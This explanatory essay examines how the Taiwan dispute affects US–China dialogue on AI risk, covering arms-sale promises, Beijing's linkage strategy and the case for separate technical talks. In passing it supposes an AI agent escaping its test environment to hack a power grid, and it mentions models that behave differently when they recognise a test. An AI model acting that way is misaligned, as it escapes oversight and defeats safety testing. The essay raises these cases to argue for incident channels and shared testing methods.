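# Taiwan as an obstacle to US–China dialogue on AI risk

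## Background on the Taiwan dispute and the AI risk talks

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of artificial intelligence, and to open a direct line for warning each other of serious AI incidents. According to The Straits Times' *China threatens to cancel summit if US approves new arms sales* (2026), unnamed sources told Kyodo, a Japanese news agency, twelve days before the summit that led to the agreement that Beijing would cancel the meeting if Washington approved new arms sales to Taiwan before then. Washington left a $14 billion arms package on hold, and Donald Trump received Xi Jinping at the White House on 24 September. The AI dialogue might not exist if Trump had approved the package's air defence missiles in mid-September, even though they have nothing to do with whether an AI model is safe to release.

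The dispute over Taiwan, which Beijing calls the Taiwan question, is more than seventy years old. Official US–China talks on AI risk (accidents, misuse, loss of human control and military use) are very new. As late as spring 2023, nobody had raised the idea of exchanges on AI, according to Pacific Forum's *Trump's Return Scrambles Outlook* (2024).

### Who governs Taiwan, and who claims it

Taiwan is an island of 23 million people with its own constitution, army and elected leaders. In 1949 the Communists under Mao Zedong won China's civil war, and the defeated Nationalists, the Kuomintang, moved the seat of their Republic of China to the island. The People's Republic of China, which the Communists founded on the mainland, has never governed Taiwan, but it regards the island as a breakaway region and has vowed to take control of it, by force if necessary. Only 12 states recognise the government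 in Taipei, according to *Arms, chips and communiqués* (2026), an explainer from the *Hindustan Times*.

Beijing's one-China principle, as described in the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. “One-China” Policy and Taiwan*, holds that there is only one China, that Taiwan is an inalienable part of it, and that the government in Beijing is the sole legal government of the whole. The United States has a different position, called the one-China policy. It recognises Beijing as the legal government of China and acknowledges Beijing's claim to Taiwan without endorsing it. Since 1979, the United States has kept official relations with Beijing and unofficial ones with Taipei.

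### What Washington has promised, and to whom

Washington made its promises to Beijing in three joint communiqués. Richard Nixon's government issued the first with China in Shanghai on 27 February 1972. In the second, which took effect on 1 January 1979, the two countries recognised each other and established diplomatic relations. In the third, of 17 August 1982, the United States said it would gradually reduce its arms sales to Taiwan. In the communiqués, the United States also acknowledged the Chinese position that there is one China and backed a peaceful settlement.

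Congress passed the Taiwan Relations Act in 1979, after Washington cut diplomatic ties with Taipei. The Act provides for unofficial relations and makes it US policy to supply Taiwan with enough defensive arms to remain able to defend itself. It leaves open whether American forces would fight for Taiwan.

In July 1982, a month before the third communiqué, Ronald Reagan authorised American diplomats to give Taipei the Six Assurances. In substance, the United States assured Taipei that it had not agreed to set a date for ending arms sales, to consult Beijing about them, or to revise the Taiwan Relations Act. It would not mediate between Taipei and Beijing or press Taipei to negotiate, and it had not changed its position on sovereignty over the island. Many accounts, including the *Hindustan Times* explainer, mistakenly list a further promise never to formally recognise Chinese sovereignty over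 Taiwan. The Congressional Research Service found no such promise in the declassified cable of 10 July 1982.

In the third communiqué, Reagan promised Beijing fewer arms sales to Taiwan, but he also promised Taipei that the sales would not end. He sought to reconcile the two promises in an internal memo written alongside the communiqué. He wrote that US willingness to reduce sales was "conditioned absolutely" on China's commitment to a peaceful solution, and that the quantity and quality of the arms should depend entirely on the threat from the mainland. On this reading, a Chinese military build-up justifies larger sales. But Beijing was not a party to the memo, and it holds Washington to the communiqué.

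The two governments also disagree about how much weight the communiqués carry. Beijing sees them as the political foundation of the whole relationship, while Washington sees them as one element of its one-China policy (Congressional Research Service, 2020). The US wording has since moved further from Beijing's. Until 2020, US administrations described their policy as guided by the communiqués and the Taiwan Relations Act. Since then, they have named the Act first and added the Six Assurances, according to the Congressional Research Service's *President Reagan’s Six Assurances to Taiwan* (2026). A State Department spokesperson repeated that version in July 2025. In June 2026, the US diplomat Michael DeSombre confirmed that Trump supported the Six Assurances, which the president had seemed to depart from after meeting Xi in Beijing. DeSombre gave no date for the arms sale, according to Sim's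 *Trump backs ‘Six Assurances’ to Taiwan but no arms sale timeline* (2026).

Beijing therefore sees an arms package as a broken promise, while Washington sees it as keeping one. The Trump administration announced an $11 billion package in December 2025, the largest until then, and the $14 billion package would be larger. Because these sales recur, any AI dialogue meant to last for years will eventually face another one.

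### "Does not support" and "opposes"

Beijing wants Washington to change its stated position on Taiwan independence, as well as show restraint on arms sales to Taiwan. American officials have long said that the United States "does not support" independence. On 24 September, Xi asked Trump to take the position of "opposing" it, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026).

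In *Xi Jinping pushes Trump to 'oppose' Taiwan independence in rare call*, Gan and Jiang (2026) quote Jennifer Welch, who worked on China and Taiwan at the National Security Council under Biden and Trump, as saying that opposing independence implies an active effort to contain the forces that Beijing regards as pro-independence. The phrase "does not support" only requires Washington to stay out of the matter.

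Much also depends on what counts as independence. Taiwan's government, under Lai Ching-te of the Democratic Progressive Party, has not formally declared it, and the Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative think tank in Washington, says it is wrong to claim that Taipei is seeking to do so. But in *特朗普明确表态不支持“台独”，引发岛内震动*, an article for China's state-run *Global Times*, 张 and 郭 (2026) describe Lai's party as relying on America to pursue independence. If Washington said it "opposes" independence as Beijing defines it, it would be opposing an elected government that it also arms.

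So far there is no sign that US policy on Taiwan has changed. After the September summit, both Taiwan's deputy foreign minister, in Focus Taiwan's *U.S. Taiwan policy unchanged after Trump-Xi summit* (2026), and the US ambassador to Beijing, in Focus Taiwan's *U.S. Taiwan policy unchanged after Trump-Xi talks* (2026), said that it was the same as before. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump* (2026) reports that Trump said there that the United States "does not support" Taiwan independence. Chiu Chui-cheng, who heads the Taiwanese government body for relations with the mainland, said the next day that initial checks had found the report untrue and that Washington should explain. Even if the Chinese account is accurate, "does not support" is not the verb that Beijing had asked for in September.

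### What AI risk talks could cover

The two governments use different names for their new dialogue. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reported that the White House calls it the Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue and says both leaders agreed to use that term for AI. Beijing calls it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), which does not include Taiwan among the eight items. Both accounts describe an exchange of views on risks and benefits, a next round in or by November 2026, and a communication channel for AI incidents.

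Warning of accidents is the most concrete of the possible subjects. In talks before the summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents that amount to national security threats. If an AI agent that an American company was testing escaped its test environment and broke into a Chinese power grid, officials in Beijing would have to decide, perhaps within hours, whether the US government had attacked them. A call from US officials could help them decide correctly. The same holds with the countries reversed. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the two governments need to make a habit of talking before such an incident happens. For now, the channel is mostly an intention. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it is unclear what kind of incident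 would justify using it or what each side would tell the other.

Testing is another candidate. AI companies and government institutes test new models for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and the results depend a good deal on their methods. Bessent said on 10 November that the dialogue would cover assessing advanced models before deployment and maintaining human oversight of them, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). Common testing methods would let each government trust the other's assurances more, but they would also reveal something about what each side's models can do and which dangers its testers look for.

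The two governments could also work together against the misuse of AI by third parties, such as criminals and terrorists. Their interests are closest here, since neither gains if someone else uses an American or Chinese model to attack a hospital or a bank. Xi proposed in September that the two countries jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI.

Biden and Xi agreed in Lima in November 2024 that people, not AI, should decide on the use of nuclear weapons. Extending that agreement to drones or targeting software would be harder, because the two militaries would have to discuss systems they might use against each other, most likely in the sea and air around Taiwan.

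Neither government has agreed to all of this. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, wrote after the summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Trump has said that beating China is what matters most in AI. These limits come from Washington's own view of AI and would remain even if the Taiwan dispute were resolved.

### Why Taiwan matters to AI itself

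Taiwan is harder to set aside in talks about AI than in talks about climate, because AI systems run largely on chips made there. The island produces most of the world's advanced semiconductors. The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) is the world's largest contract chipmaker, meaning it makes chips to other companies' designs. Its customers include Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips.

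In February 2026, Bloomberg Economics estimated that a US–China conflict over Taiwan would cost about $10.6 trillion in the first year, or roughly 9.6% of world GDP. This was the most extreme of the five scenarios it modelled, and the figure covers the whole economy, not just AI. The estimate counted AI data centres among the users who would lose their chips. A war over the island would severely restrict American AI companies' supply of new computing power, which makes Taiwan's chip factories a vulnerability for Washington. US technology controls already limit which advanced chips Chinese companies can buy, including chips that TSMC makes, and Beijing resents these limits.

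### Three ways Taiwan could obstruct the talks

To say that Taiwan is an obstacle can mean quite different things, and the evidence for each looks different.

Taiwan could stop talks from starting. Beijing might refuse to meet, or refuse the summit at which leaders would approve a dialogue, unless Washington takes or refrains from some action on Taiwan. The reported threat of September 2026 was of this kind. Outsiders can spot such a condition when a government states it publicly, but they may never learn of one that diplomats pass on privately, or of a proposal that nobody made because everyone expected a refusal.

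The dispute over Taiwan could also **interrupt talks** already under way. In August 2022, Beijing suspended climate talks and several military channels after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited the island. Interruptions are the easiest form of obstacle to document, because the government that suspends talks usually announces it and gives its reason. It is harder to attribute the length of an interruption to Taiwan, since other disputes may arise before the talks resume.

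The Taiwan dispute could also **leave the talks without substance**. Delegations would meet on schedule and publish a communiqué, but avoid every subject that bears on a war in the Taiwan Strait, including much of military AI and perhaps the more revealing parts of testing. The dialogue would look healthy to anyone who only counted meetings. This form of obstruction is the hardest to prove, because secrecy, commercial rivalry and lack of interest can all produce the same thin agenda.

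The distinction affects which remedies could help. A hotline that technicians keep running through a crisis gives some protection against interruption, but it does nothing for a dialogue that never began and little for one in which the participants have nothing to say.

### Four views of the problem

The disagreement is largely over whether to use linkage, which makes progress or contact on one subject depend on the other side's conduct on another, or insulation, which keeps the subjects separate.

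Beijing holds that Taiwan comes first. Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026) reports that China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, counts respect for sovereignty, territorial integrity and core interests as part of the basis for the whole relationship. Those who want to keep the AI talks separate from the dispute reply that an AI accident could hurt both countries whatever happens over Taiwan, so the talks should continue during any quarrel about the island. Others think technology controls are the deeper barrier, and analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) name new US curbs on AI chips among the threats to the détente. People in Taipei and Taiwan's supporters in Washington fear that a US–China understanding will harm Taiwan, which is why the Heritage Foundation urged Trump not to use arms sales as bargaining leverage with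 Beijing.

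## Beijing's case for putting Taiwan first

China's case for linkage is that the two governments should address Taiwan before other subjects, whether or not those subjects, such as AI, have any connection to it. In May 2026 Wang Yi called Taiwan the most important and sensitive issue between the two countries, and purely China's internal affair, according to The Express Tribune (2026). If he is right, the United States is arming one side in a Chinese domestic dispute when it sells missiles to Taipei, and is poorly placed to ask China for help on other subjects.

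### Sovereignty, trust and favours

Beijing has tried to write this order into the official description of the relationship. In May 2026 Xi and Trump agreed to build what the Chinese side calls a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", and in September, according to the Chinese side, they added that it would rest on respect, fairness and reciprocity. Beijing defines respect as respect for each other's sovereignty and territorial integrity, political system and core interests, according to i-Media (2026), a Taiwanese outlet. "Core interests" is Beijing's term for matters on which it will not compromise. Bao Chengke, a Shanghai researcher on Taiwan, told the Hong Kong China News Agency (2026) that Xi had again made clear that Taiwan is the core of those interests. Accepting this definition of respect therefore means agreeing that Taiwan comes before trade deals and AI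 talks.

Beijing's case also rests on trust. Xi told Biden in Lima in November 2024 that a man cannot establish himself without credibility, and that the United States would undermine trust between the countries if it said one thing and did another, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's account, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024). On this view, a government that breaks its word on arms sales to Taiwan can't be trusted on other matters either. Wang Yi made a similar point about climate cooperation in 2021 to John Kerry, then the US climate envoy.

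This argument is stronger for AI than for most subjects. Officials can count soybeans and inspect missile silos, but another government would find it very hard, at least in the first hours, to check an assurance that a hacking AI agent escaped by accident. The value of that assurance depends largely on the reputation of the government that gives it. Still, Beijing does not act as if trust were wholly indivisible. At the September summit, Xi welcomed a new trade arrangement with the same administration he was pressing over Taiwan.

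The last step in Beijing's argument is that Washington cannot arm Taiwan and expect China's help elsewhere. American officials reject the connection. David Perdue, the US ambassador to Beijing, said in September that Washington had told China to stop giving Iran any help in its war with the United States. Perdue called this a separate issue that Washington would not tie to its commitments on Taiwan, according to the Taiwanese outlet Newtalk (2026). Beijing sees this as asking for a concession while refusing to discuss what China wants in return.

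### From red line to foundation

Beijing publishes its position mainly in readouts, the summaries governments issue after their leaders meet. Between 2024 and 2026, Beijing's demand for American restraint hardly changed, but Xi changed the consequences he attached to it.

In Lima, Xi named four red lines that Washington must not challenge, in this order: Taiwan, democracy and human rights, China's path and system, and China's right to development. He called them the most important "guardrails and safety nets" of the relationship. Biden's officials had used "guardrails" chiefly to mean the channels of communication that keep competition from turning into conflict, but Xi used it to mean American restraint, which Beijing put ahead of talks. In the same speech he did call for more dialogue and cooperation, mentioning AI and climate change, but only after he had listed the red lines.

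Foreign analysts thought Xi's remarks to Biden were meant for the next president. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, interpreted the red lines as an attempt to set the terms for Trump's second administration. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, described the passage about words and actions as a warning to Trump and probably also a sign of frustration with Biden.

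When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, Xi called Taiwan the most important issue in China–US relations. He said the relationship would be stable overall if the two sides handled the issue properly. If they did not, there would be clashes and even conflicts, "putting the entire relationship in great jeopardy", according to the English text from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The text also lists several fields in which the countries should do more together, including health, tourism and law enforcement, but not AI.

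In September Xi put the same condition as an offer. Careful American handling of Taiwan would "lay a solid foundation" for strategic cooperation and the wider relationship, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Chinese state media released these remarks hours before the rest of the readout, as Gan and Jiang noted, and had done much the same in May. Four days after Xi's September remarks, a Xinhua column that interprets his statements said instead that careful handling would remove interference with cooperation. This wording fits better with the AI dialogue the two leaders had just approved, because cooperation can start before interference is removed but needs a foundation first. It may be only a change of phrasing.

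At Shenzhen in November, Xi asked the United States to persist in doing the right thing on Taiwan and to avoid major upsets in the relationship. Zhu Songling, a professor of Taiwan studies at Beijing Union University, told China News Service (2026), a state agency, that the first request sets a direction and the second sets a line that neither side may cross. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, said the thing to watch was whether Washington kept its word in its arms sales, official contacts with Taipei and military activities.

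Xi did not threaten to suspend talks on AI in any of these four meetings, according to the published accounts. His condition is general, so Beijing can decide later what violates it and which talks will be affected. Outsiders also know of the condition almost entirely from Chinese accounts. The White House left Taiwan out of its fact sheet on the September summit, according to Focus Taiwan's *White House fact sheet omits Taiwan in Xi-Trump talks* (2026). Trump told reporters that the two leaders "didn't talk about it too much", according to Chew's *Trump and Xi didn't 'talk much' about Taiwan* (2026). Chinese readouts are also addressed to audiences in China and Taiwan, so the space they give to Taiwan is poor evidence of how long the leaders discussed it.

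### What it means to "persist"

When Xi asked Trump in September to oppose Taiwan independence, his wording implied that this was already American policy. The official English version is "adhere to the correct position", and the verb in the Chinese text published by Xinhua, 坚持 (*jianchi*), means to persist in something or hold to it. At Lima, Xi had asked Biden to oppose independence "unequivocally", which sounds like a request for something Washington had not yet done.

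A Taiwanese commentary in i-Media argued that Xi chose the verb to make it seem that Trump had already agreed. The Chinese readout records no answer from Trump on the point. Perdue answered the next day with the usual American wording, "does not support".

Beijing may not believe that Trump already opposes independence. Bao sees grounds for thinking that he is moving that way. Trump had said that he did not want to fight a war 9,500 miles away, and several arms sales were running late. But Gan and Jiang reported that China had privately asked the administration in 2025 to declare its opposition, which it would have had little reason to do if it thought it already had that declaration. Beijing more likely chose the verb to press a claim about Trump's position than to describe what it believes. Even that may be reading too much into the word, since *jianchi* is one of the most common verbs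 in Chinese official prose and often means little more than "uphold".

The claim could still matter when Trump decides on the $14 billion package. If opposing independence is already American policy, approving the missiles looks like a retreat from it, and Beijing can say it is responding to a broken commitment. If the policy is still the older one of not supporting independence, the sale continues what every president since 1979 has done.

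Chinese scholars were nonetheless pleased with weaker wording. After Shenzhen, Bao welcomed Trump's reported statement that the United States "does not support" independence as the current administration's first formal expression of that position. The claim that it was the first is hard to reconcile with Perdue's words in September, or with Bao's own remark that month that Trump had told the press the same thing after the May visit. This inconsistency suggests that Beijing can present the weaker wording as progress when it wants the relationship to stay calm.

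### The quarrel over the 1982 communiqué

When Chinese officials accuse Washington of breaking its word, they are referring to the third US–China joint communiqué, of August 1982. In it the United States stated that it did not seek a long-term policy of selling arms to Taiwan, and that sales would not exceed, in quality or quantity, the level of the years since the two countries had established diplomatic relations. It also promised to reduce sales gradually, leading "over a period of time, to a final resolution". Xi said at Lima that the three joint communiqués "must be observed", and Wang repeated the demand in May 2026.

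Beijing reads these statements as a promise to cap arms sales to Taiwan, reduce them and eventually end them. On that reading, Washington has been in breach for decades, and packages of $11 billion and $14 billion are flagrant violations. Beijing does not accept that its own conduct towards Taiwan could release Washington from the promise, because it considers the island part of China and holds that no foreign government can set conditions on how China recovers it.

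The United States replies that its promise on arms was conditional from the start. The communiqué records China's policy of striving for peaceful reunification before the passage on arms, and the United States made its statement "having in mind" what both sides had said. Reagan's internal memo made the condition explicit. When Perdue defended the policy in September, he cited the communiqués together with the Taiwan Relations Act and the Six Assurances as if they formed a single commitment, but Beijing agreed only to the communiqués.

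The communiqué partly supports each side. It plainly says that arms sales should fall, and they have not, but it gives no deadline, and the phrase "final resolution" is vague enough for both governments to have signed it. Neither is likely to persuade the other now, because each takes the other's behaviour as proof that its own reading is right. Chinese military drills around Taiwan have escalated over the past five years, as Chew noted, and on Reagan's reading a greater threat justifies more arms. Beijing replies that the arms encourage the separatism that makes the drills necessary. Agreeing on a clarification of the old wording would therefore do little to protect an AI dialogue, because the next arms package would restart the argument.

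### Charging for talks

A government could hold all these views and still keep talking about AI, so explaining why Beijing might suspend the talks also requires considering bargaining. If Beijing believes that Washington wants the talks more than Beijing does, it can demand concessions in return for holding them.

If an AI dialogue is worth ten units to Washington and four to Beijing, Beijing loses four by suspending it and Washington loses ten. Beijing still gains overall if Washington then delays an arms sale to restore the dialogue and Beijing values that delay at more than four. Washington may rationally agree, since it would otherwise lose ten. But because Washington might refuse, Beijing needs either a large potential concession or a threat that does Beijing little harm to carry out. If the values were reversed, the threat would be a bad one, because suspension would hurt Beijing more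 than Washington.

There are small signs of this thinking in the diplomatic record. In *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the Chinese spokesperson made a point of saying that Xi had met Biden "upon request", which presents the meeting as something Beijing granted. Trump has bargained too. After the May summit he called the $14 billion arms package "a very good negotiating chip", according to Gan and Jiang. Associated Press' *Trump weighs Taiwan arms package after summit aimed at steadying US-China ties* (2026) reported that he had just said he was undecided about it after hearing Xi's concerns. Trump may have had other reasons for the delay that followed, but to Beijing it must look as if pressure works.

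If Beijing were acting purely on principle, it would suspend all talks, or at least those closest to the offence. If it were bargaining, it would first suspend the talks that Washington values most and Beijing can most easily do without, and keep those it needs, such as talks on tariffs. Its choice of military and climate channels among the eight measures of August 2022, and of arms control in 2024, looks more like bargaining. If American officials come to see the AI incident channel as indispensable, Beijing will have more reason to suspend it.

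### Beijing's own stake in AI talks

It is not clear, however, that Washington wants AI talks more than Beijing does. At the White House, Xi proposed joint work against misuse and said that AI must stay under human control and that the two countries could continue their dialogue. Hours earlier, Trump had written that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" (Stan 2026, *'Always under human control'*). That week Trump also told the United Nations that the United States would reject any global mechanism to control the technology, and earlier in the month he had called fears about AI a hoax. If both men meant what they said, Xi would regret losing the talks more than Trump would, and Beijing can expect little in return for holding them. Some in Trump's administration, above all Bessent, take a different view, and Xi may have spoken partly to look responsible. But Beijing would be taking a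 risk if it assumed that suspending the AI dialogue would hurt Trump.

Beijing has also applied its doctrine unevenly. Five months after the Trump administration announced the $11 billion arms package, Xi received Trump in Beijing with a state banquet. Putting Taiwan first evidently does not rule out a summit after a sale of that size, at least when Beijing wants one.

Some Chinese statements suggest keeping channels open during the dispute. According to i-Media's summary, the September Xinhua column recommended regular dialogue between the two militaries and more communication between ministries to manage differences and build mutual trust. The column treats trust as a result of talks, whereas Xi's Lima speech treats its absence as damaging everything else. Bao, who is not conciliatory on Taiwan, argued that China should use contacts at many levels to change how Americans think about the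 island. Bao was not writing about AI, but the same reasoning would apply to an AI dialogue, since a government that wants to persuade Americans loses an opportunity to do so each time it stops meeting them.

If Trump approves the $14 billion arms package, Beijing's doctrine would justify suspending the AI dialogue, but Beijing also has its own reasons to continue it. It could instead protest the sale through measures such as military exercises or sanctions on American arms makers, without giving up talks that it says it wants.

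## The case for keeping AI risk talks separate from Taiwan

The case for keeping AI risk talks separate from Taiwan begins with Beijing's own interest in them. If a terrorist group used an AI model to design a virus, the disease would spread in both China and the United States, regardless of their dispute over Taiwan. *The U.S. and China Need Ground Rules for AI Dangers* (2022), a commentary from the Washington think tank CNAS, made an early version of this argument about three months before Nancy Pelosi's visit to the island. It acknowledged that the two countries trusted each other less than in 2014, when their experts first discussed the risks of AI, but argued that the threat of AI accidents made joint steps more important than ever.

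### Why the danger peaks in a crisis

Another reason to keep the talks separate, besides accidents, is that governments may misread each other's AI systems. Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University, warns in Xiao, Sun and colleagues' *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026) that governments may find it harder to tell a malfunction from a deliberate attack as AI systems become more autonomous. Xiao adds that this ambiguity could itself be destabilising in a crisis.

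A call from Beijing explaining an AI malfunction can matter much more in a crisis than in a quiet period. In a hypothetical case with invented numbers, an AI-steered Chinese patrol boat malfunctions and turns towards an American destroyer near Taiwan. The destroyer's commander will fire if the chance of an attack seems higher than 20%. In a quiet month, the commander might put that chance at 1% and hold fire even without a call. During large Chinese drills, the commander might put it at 30%, and a call that lowered the estimate to 10% could prevent a battle.

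However, a government planning an attack would also want to say that its boat had malfunctioned. For the estimate to fall from 30% to 10%, the Americans must believe that Beijing would be about four times as likely to make the call after a real malfunction as during an attack. The call alone will rarely convince them of that. Officials have a better chance if they already know each other and have agreed what evidence to send, which they have to do before the crisis. The two governments therefore have a reason to hold regular talks as well as to install a telephone line.

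If Beijing suspends the talks over an arms sale to Taiwan or a visit there, it cuts off contact on AI risk just as tension over the island rises. In an essay, Xiao fears that safety cooperation will become "politically difficult precisely when it is most necessary". But Xiao blames the American habit of treating AI as a contest, and the essay never mentions Taiwan.

### From Kissinger to Bessent

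When Biden's officials called for "guardrails", they were arguing for keeping talks separate from the dispute over Taiwan. Biden and Xi agreed in Bali in November 2022, three months after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, to manage competition between their countries, according to Glaser's *The Bali Summit* (2023). Sarah Beran, who was then the top China official on Biden's National Security Council, still holds this view. In NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026), she said there was "no more important topic" for the two countries to discuss than AI, and that it was also among the hardest.

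Henry Kissinger, who negotiated the first US–China communiqué for Nixon, and the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison made the best-known proposal in *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023). They urged Biden and Xi to talk privately around that November's Asia-Pacific summit in San Francisco. Each leader would explain how he judged the dangers of AI, what his country was doing to prevent catastrophic uses, and how it kept its companies from exporting risks. A group of American and Chinese scientists would then advise them, as in unofficial "track two" talks. Formal negotiations and an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency would come later.

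Kissinger and Allison, who did not mention Taiwan, based their argument on the Cold War, when Washington and Moscow raced to build nuclear weapons but found "islands of shared interests", such as keeping the bomb from terrorists and other states. They noted that AI differs because private companies lead its development, it moves too fast for negotiations that take decades, and outsiders cannot count models as they count missiles. This last difference weakens the case for separate talks more than they acknowledged, because it supports Beijing's argument that cooperation depends on trust.

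R. David Edelman of MIT, who takes part in track two meetings on AI, said in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that the meetings rest on "mutual interest" and not on "mutual trust". On this view, a government has reason to warn even a rival it distrusts about a runaway model if it expects silence to be worse for itself. This reasoning works for warnings because the government giving the warning wants to be believed. It works less well for a pledge to stop building something, which a government might gain by breaking.

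Bessent, the Trump administration's main advocate of AI talks, is hawkish on China. In June 2026 he said that America's biggest risk on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). A week later he told Curi and Caputo (2026, *Scoop*) that Washington was open to discussing "shared risks".

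Bessent discussed the new dialogue on 10 November in a speech to the National Committee on US–China Relations, a non-profit that promotes exchanges between the countries. He said it should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and that Americans should "harbor no illusions" about their differences with China, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He thus treats the rivalry as a reason to hold the talks. But he speaks for a president who has shown little interest in new guardrails.

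### Who gains, and who can walk away

People who want to keep AI risk talks separate from Taiwan tend to assume that both countries gain about equally from the talks. Their argument strictly requires only that each country gain something, but equality matters because the government that gains less can more easily threaten to leave.

The assumption is reasonable for incident warnings, since neither government knows whose model will cause the first serious accident. It is also reasonable for keeping AI-designed weapons from terrorists, which Edelman counts among both countries' concerns. Exchanges on testing are less even, because the country with the better methods gives away more than it learns. Chinese models are catching up, which may narrow that difference. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated in October that the best of them scored about 3% below their American rivals on benchmarks, down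 from 15% earlier in the year, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). But an official who believes nothing else matters if China wins will still ask who gains more from an exchange, and may reject one that would make both countries safer.

The second assumption, that neither side can gain by withholding talks, is the weakest. After Beijing cut off military talks in 2022, Washington tried to restart them. Beran told NPR that her colleagues used track two meetings to float ideas about the level and topics of renewed talks, then negotiated on them through formal channels. In November 2023, Pentagon and White House officials asked retired American officers visiting Beijing to sound out their Chinese counterparts, according to The Wire China (2024). A government that sees its rival trying this hard to resume talks will conclude that it can demand something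 in return. Beran did not say what, if anything, Washington gave Beijing.

An incident channel should be harder to use as leverage than military talks in general, because a government that closes it also loses its own means of explaining an accident. This deters Beijing from closing the channel only if Chinese leaders think they might need it themselves. They may expect Washington to need it more, since American companies have the most capable models.

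Keeping the talks separate from Taiwan also requires them to stay technical, which is possible for some topics. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested at a Brookings event in October that the two sides exchange methods for testing whether a model might escape human control, including methods for models that behave differently when they recognise a test. Kyle Chan of Brookings proposed starting with "selective sharing" of limited information about incidents, some of it already public. Neither proposal requires discussing Taiwan. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, rejected arms control as a framework for now because the two governments see the risks differently and lack the necessary data. He preferred standards and guidelines, which are more modest than what Kissinger and Allison had in mind.

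Talks on military AI are much harder to keep technical. At an unofficial meeting in April 2022, described by CISS (2022), experts from both countries compared definitions of lethal autonomous weapons. They agreed that any use of force must comply with international law, but found that the difficulty was how each side understood compliance. A definition also determines which weapons a rule would cover, and many of those weapons would matter in a war over Taiwan. Sun Chenghao, writing with Xiao and colleagues, recommends that the governments build on military principles they have already agreed on, avoid rushing into substantive military dialogue, and look for cooperation in less sensitive areas. This is sensible advice for keeping talks going, but it delays discussion of the danger involving the patrol boat, which is the best reason to keep talking during a crisis.

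### The charge that talks become a prize

Critics in Washington argue that engagement gives Beijing leverage. An administration that has announced a dialogue as an achievement will want to protect it. When Beijing hints that an arms sale to Taiwan would harm the talks, US officials delay the sale, then make another concession after the next hint, while China only has to attend. The critics add that Chinese delegates cannot say much of value, because officials keep to approved positions, scholars depend on the state for their posts, and only the top leadership can commit the country to anything.

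Supporters of dialogue concede that earlier talks went badly. Ryan Hass of Brookings, who worked on China in the Obama White House, called the only official AI talks of the Biden years "shambolic" because the two sides arrived with different expectations about the agenda and the outcome. Those talks produced no decisions and no joint statement, according to China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024). In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) also called earlier dialogues failures but argued that this time could be different.

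Supporters of keeping the subjects separate reply that making concessions to Beijing in return for talks is linkage, which they oppose. If Washington kept the subjects apart, it would approve or refuse an arms sale on its military merits and let Beijing decide whether to keep talking. If Beijing left, Washington would lose the talks but keep its freedom over the sale. This answer is good in principle, but separation works only if both governments maintain it, and either one can link the subjects on its own. Critics can also point to the $14 billion arms package, which Trump still has on hold.

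Critics are right that Chinese delegates cannot speak freely, but they conclude too much from this. Delegates do not need to speak freely to report that a particular model has escaped from a particular laboratory, and engineers can check that report against what they find afterwards. Central control can even help. Chan said an official dialogue matters partly because it gives Chinese participants a "green light from the top" to engage. These points apply much less to military plans, which even a delegate with permission to talk would have strong reasons to hide.

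### What the unofficial meetings have produced

Americans and Chinese have discussed AI risk longest in track two meetings. Brookings and CISS have run the main series since October 2019 and had held 14 rounds by February 2026. The Chinese side has ties to the state. Its first chair, Fu Ying, is a former vice foreign minister, and one of its leaders works at the military's National University of Defense Technology. In a separate series, the Chinese delegation included a former ambassador to Washington, according to Tencent News' *The Third Meeting of the China-U.S. AI Track Two Dialogue Held Successfully* (2025). Such people are unlikely to depart much from Beijing's positions, but they can relay messages to the government.

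Their most tangible product is a shared glossary of AI terms, published in August 2024. Two governments discussing an AI system that got out of control would first have to agree on what "control" means. Participants also claim some credit for the Lima statement on nuclear weapons. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official who leads the American team, said in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025) that the two teams had found they agreed on human control of nuclear launches before Biden and Xi endorsed the principle. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, told NPR that the statement would have been impossible without years of quiet track two work. Both men took part in such meetings, and the leaders might have agreed on such a general principle without those meetings.

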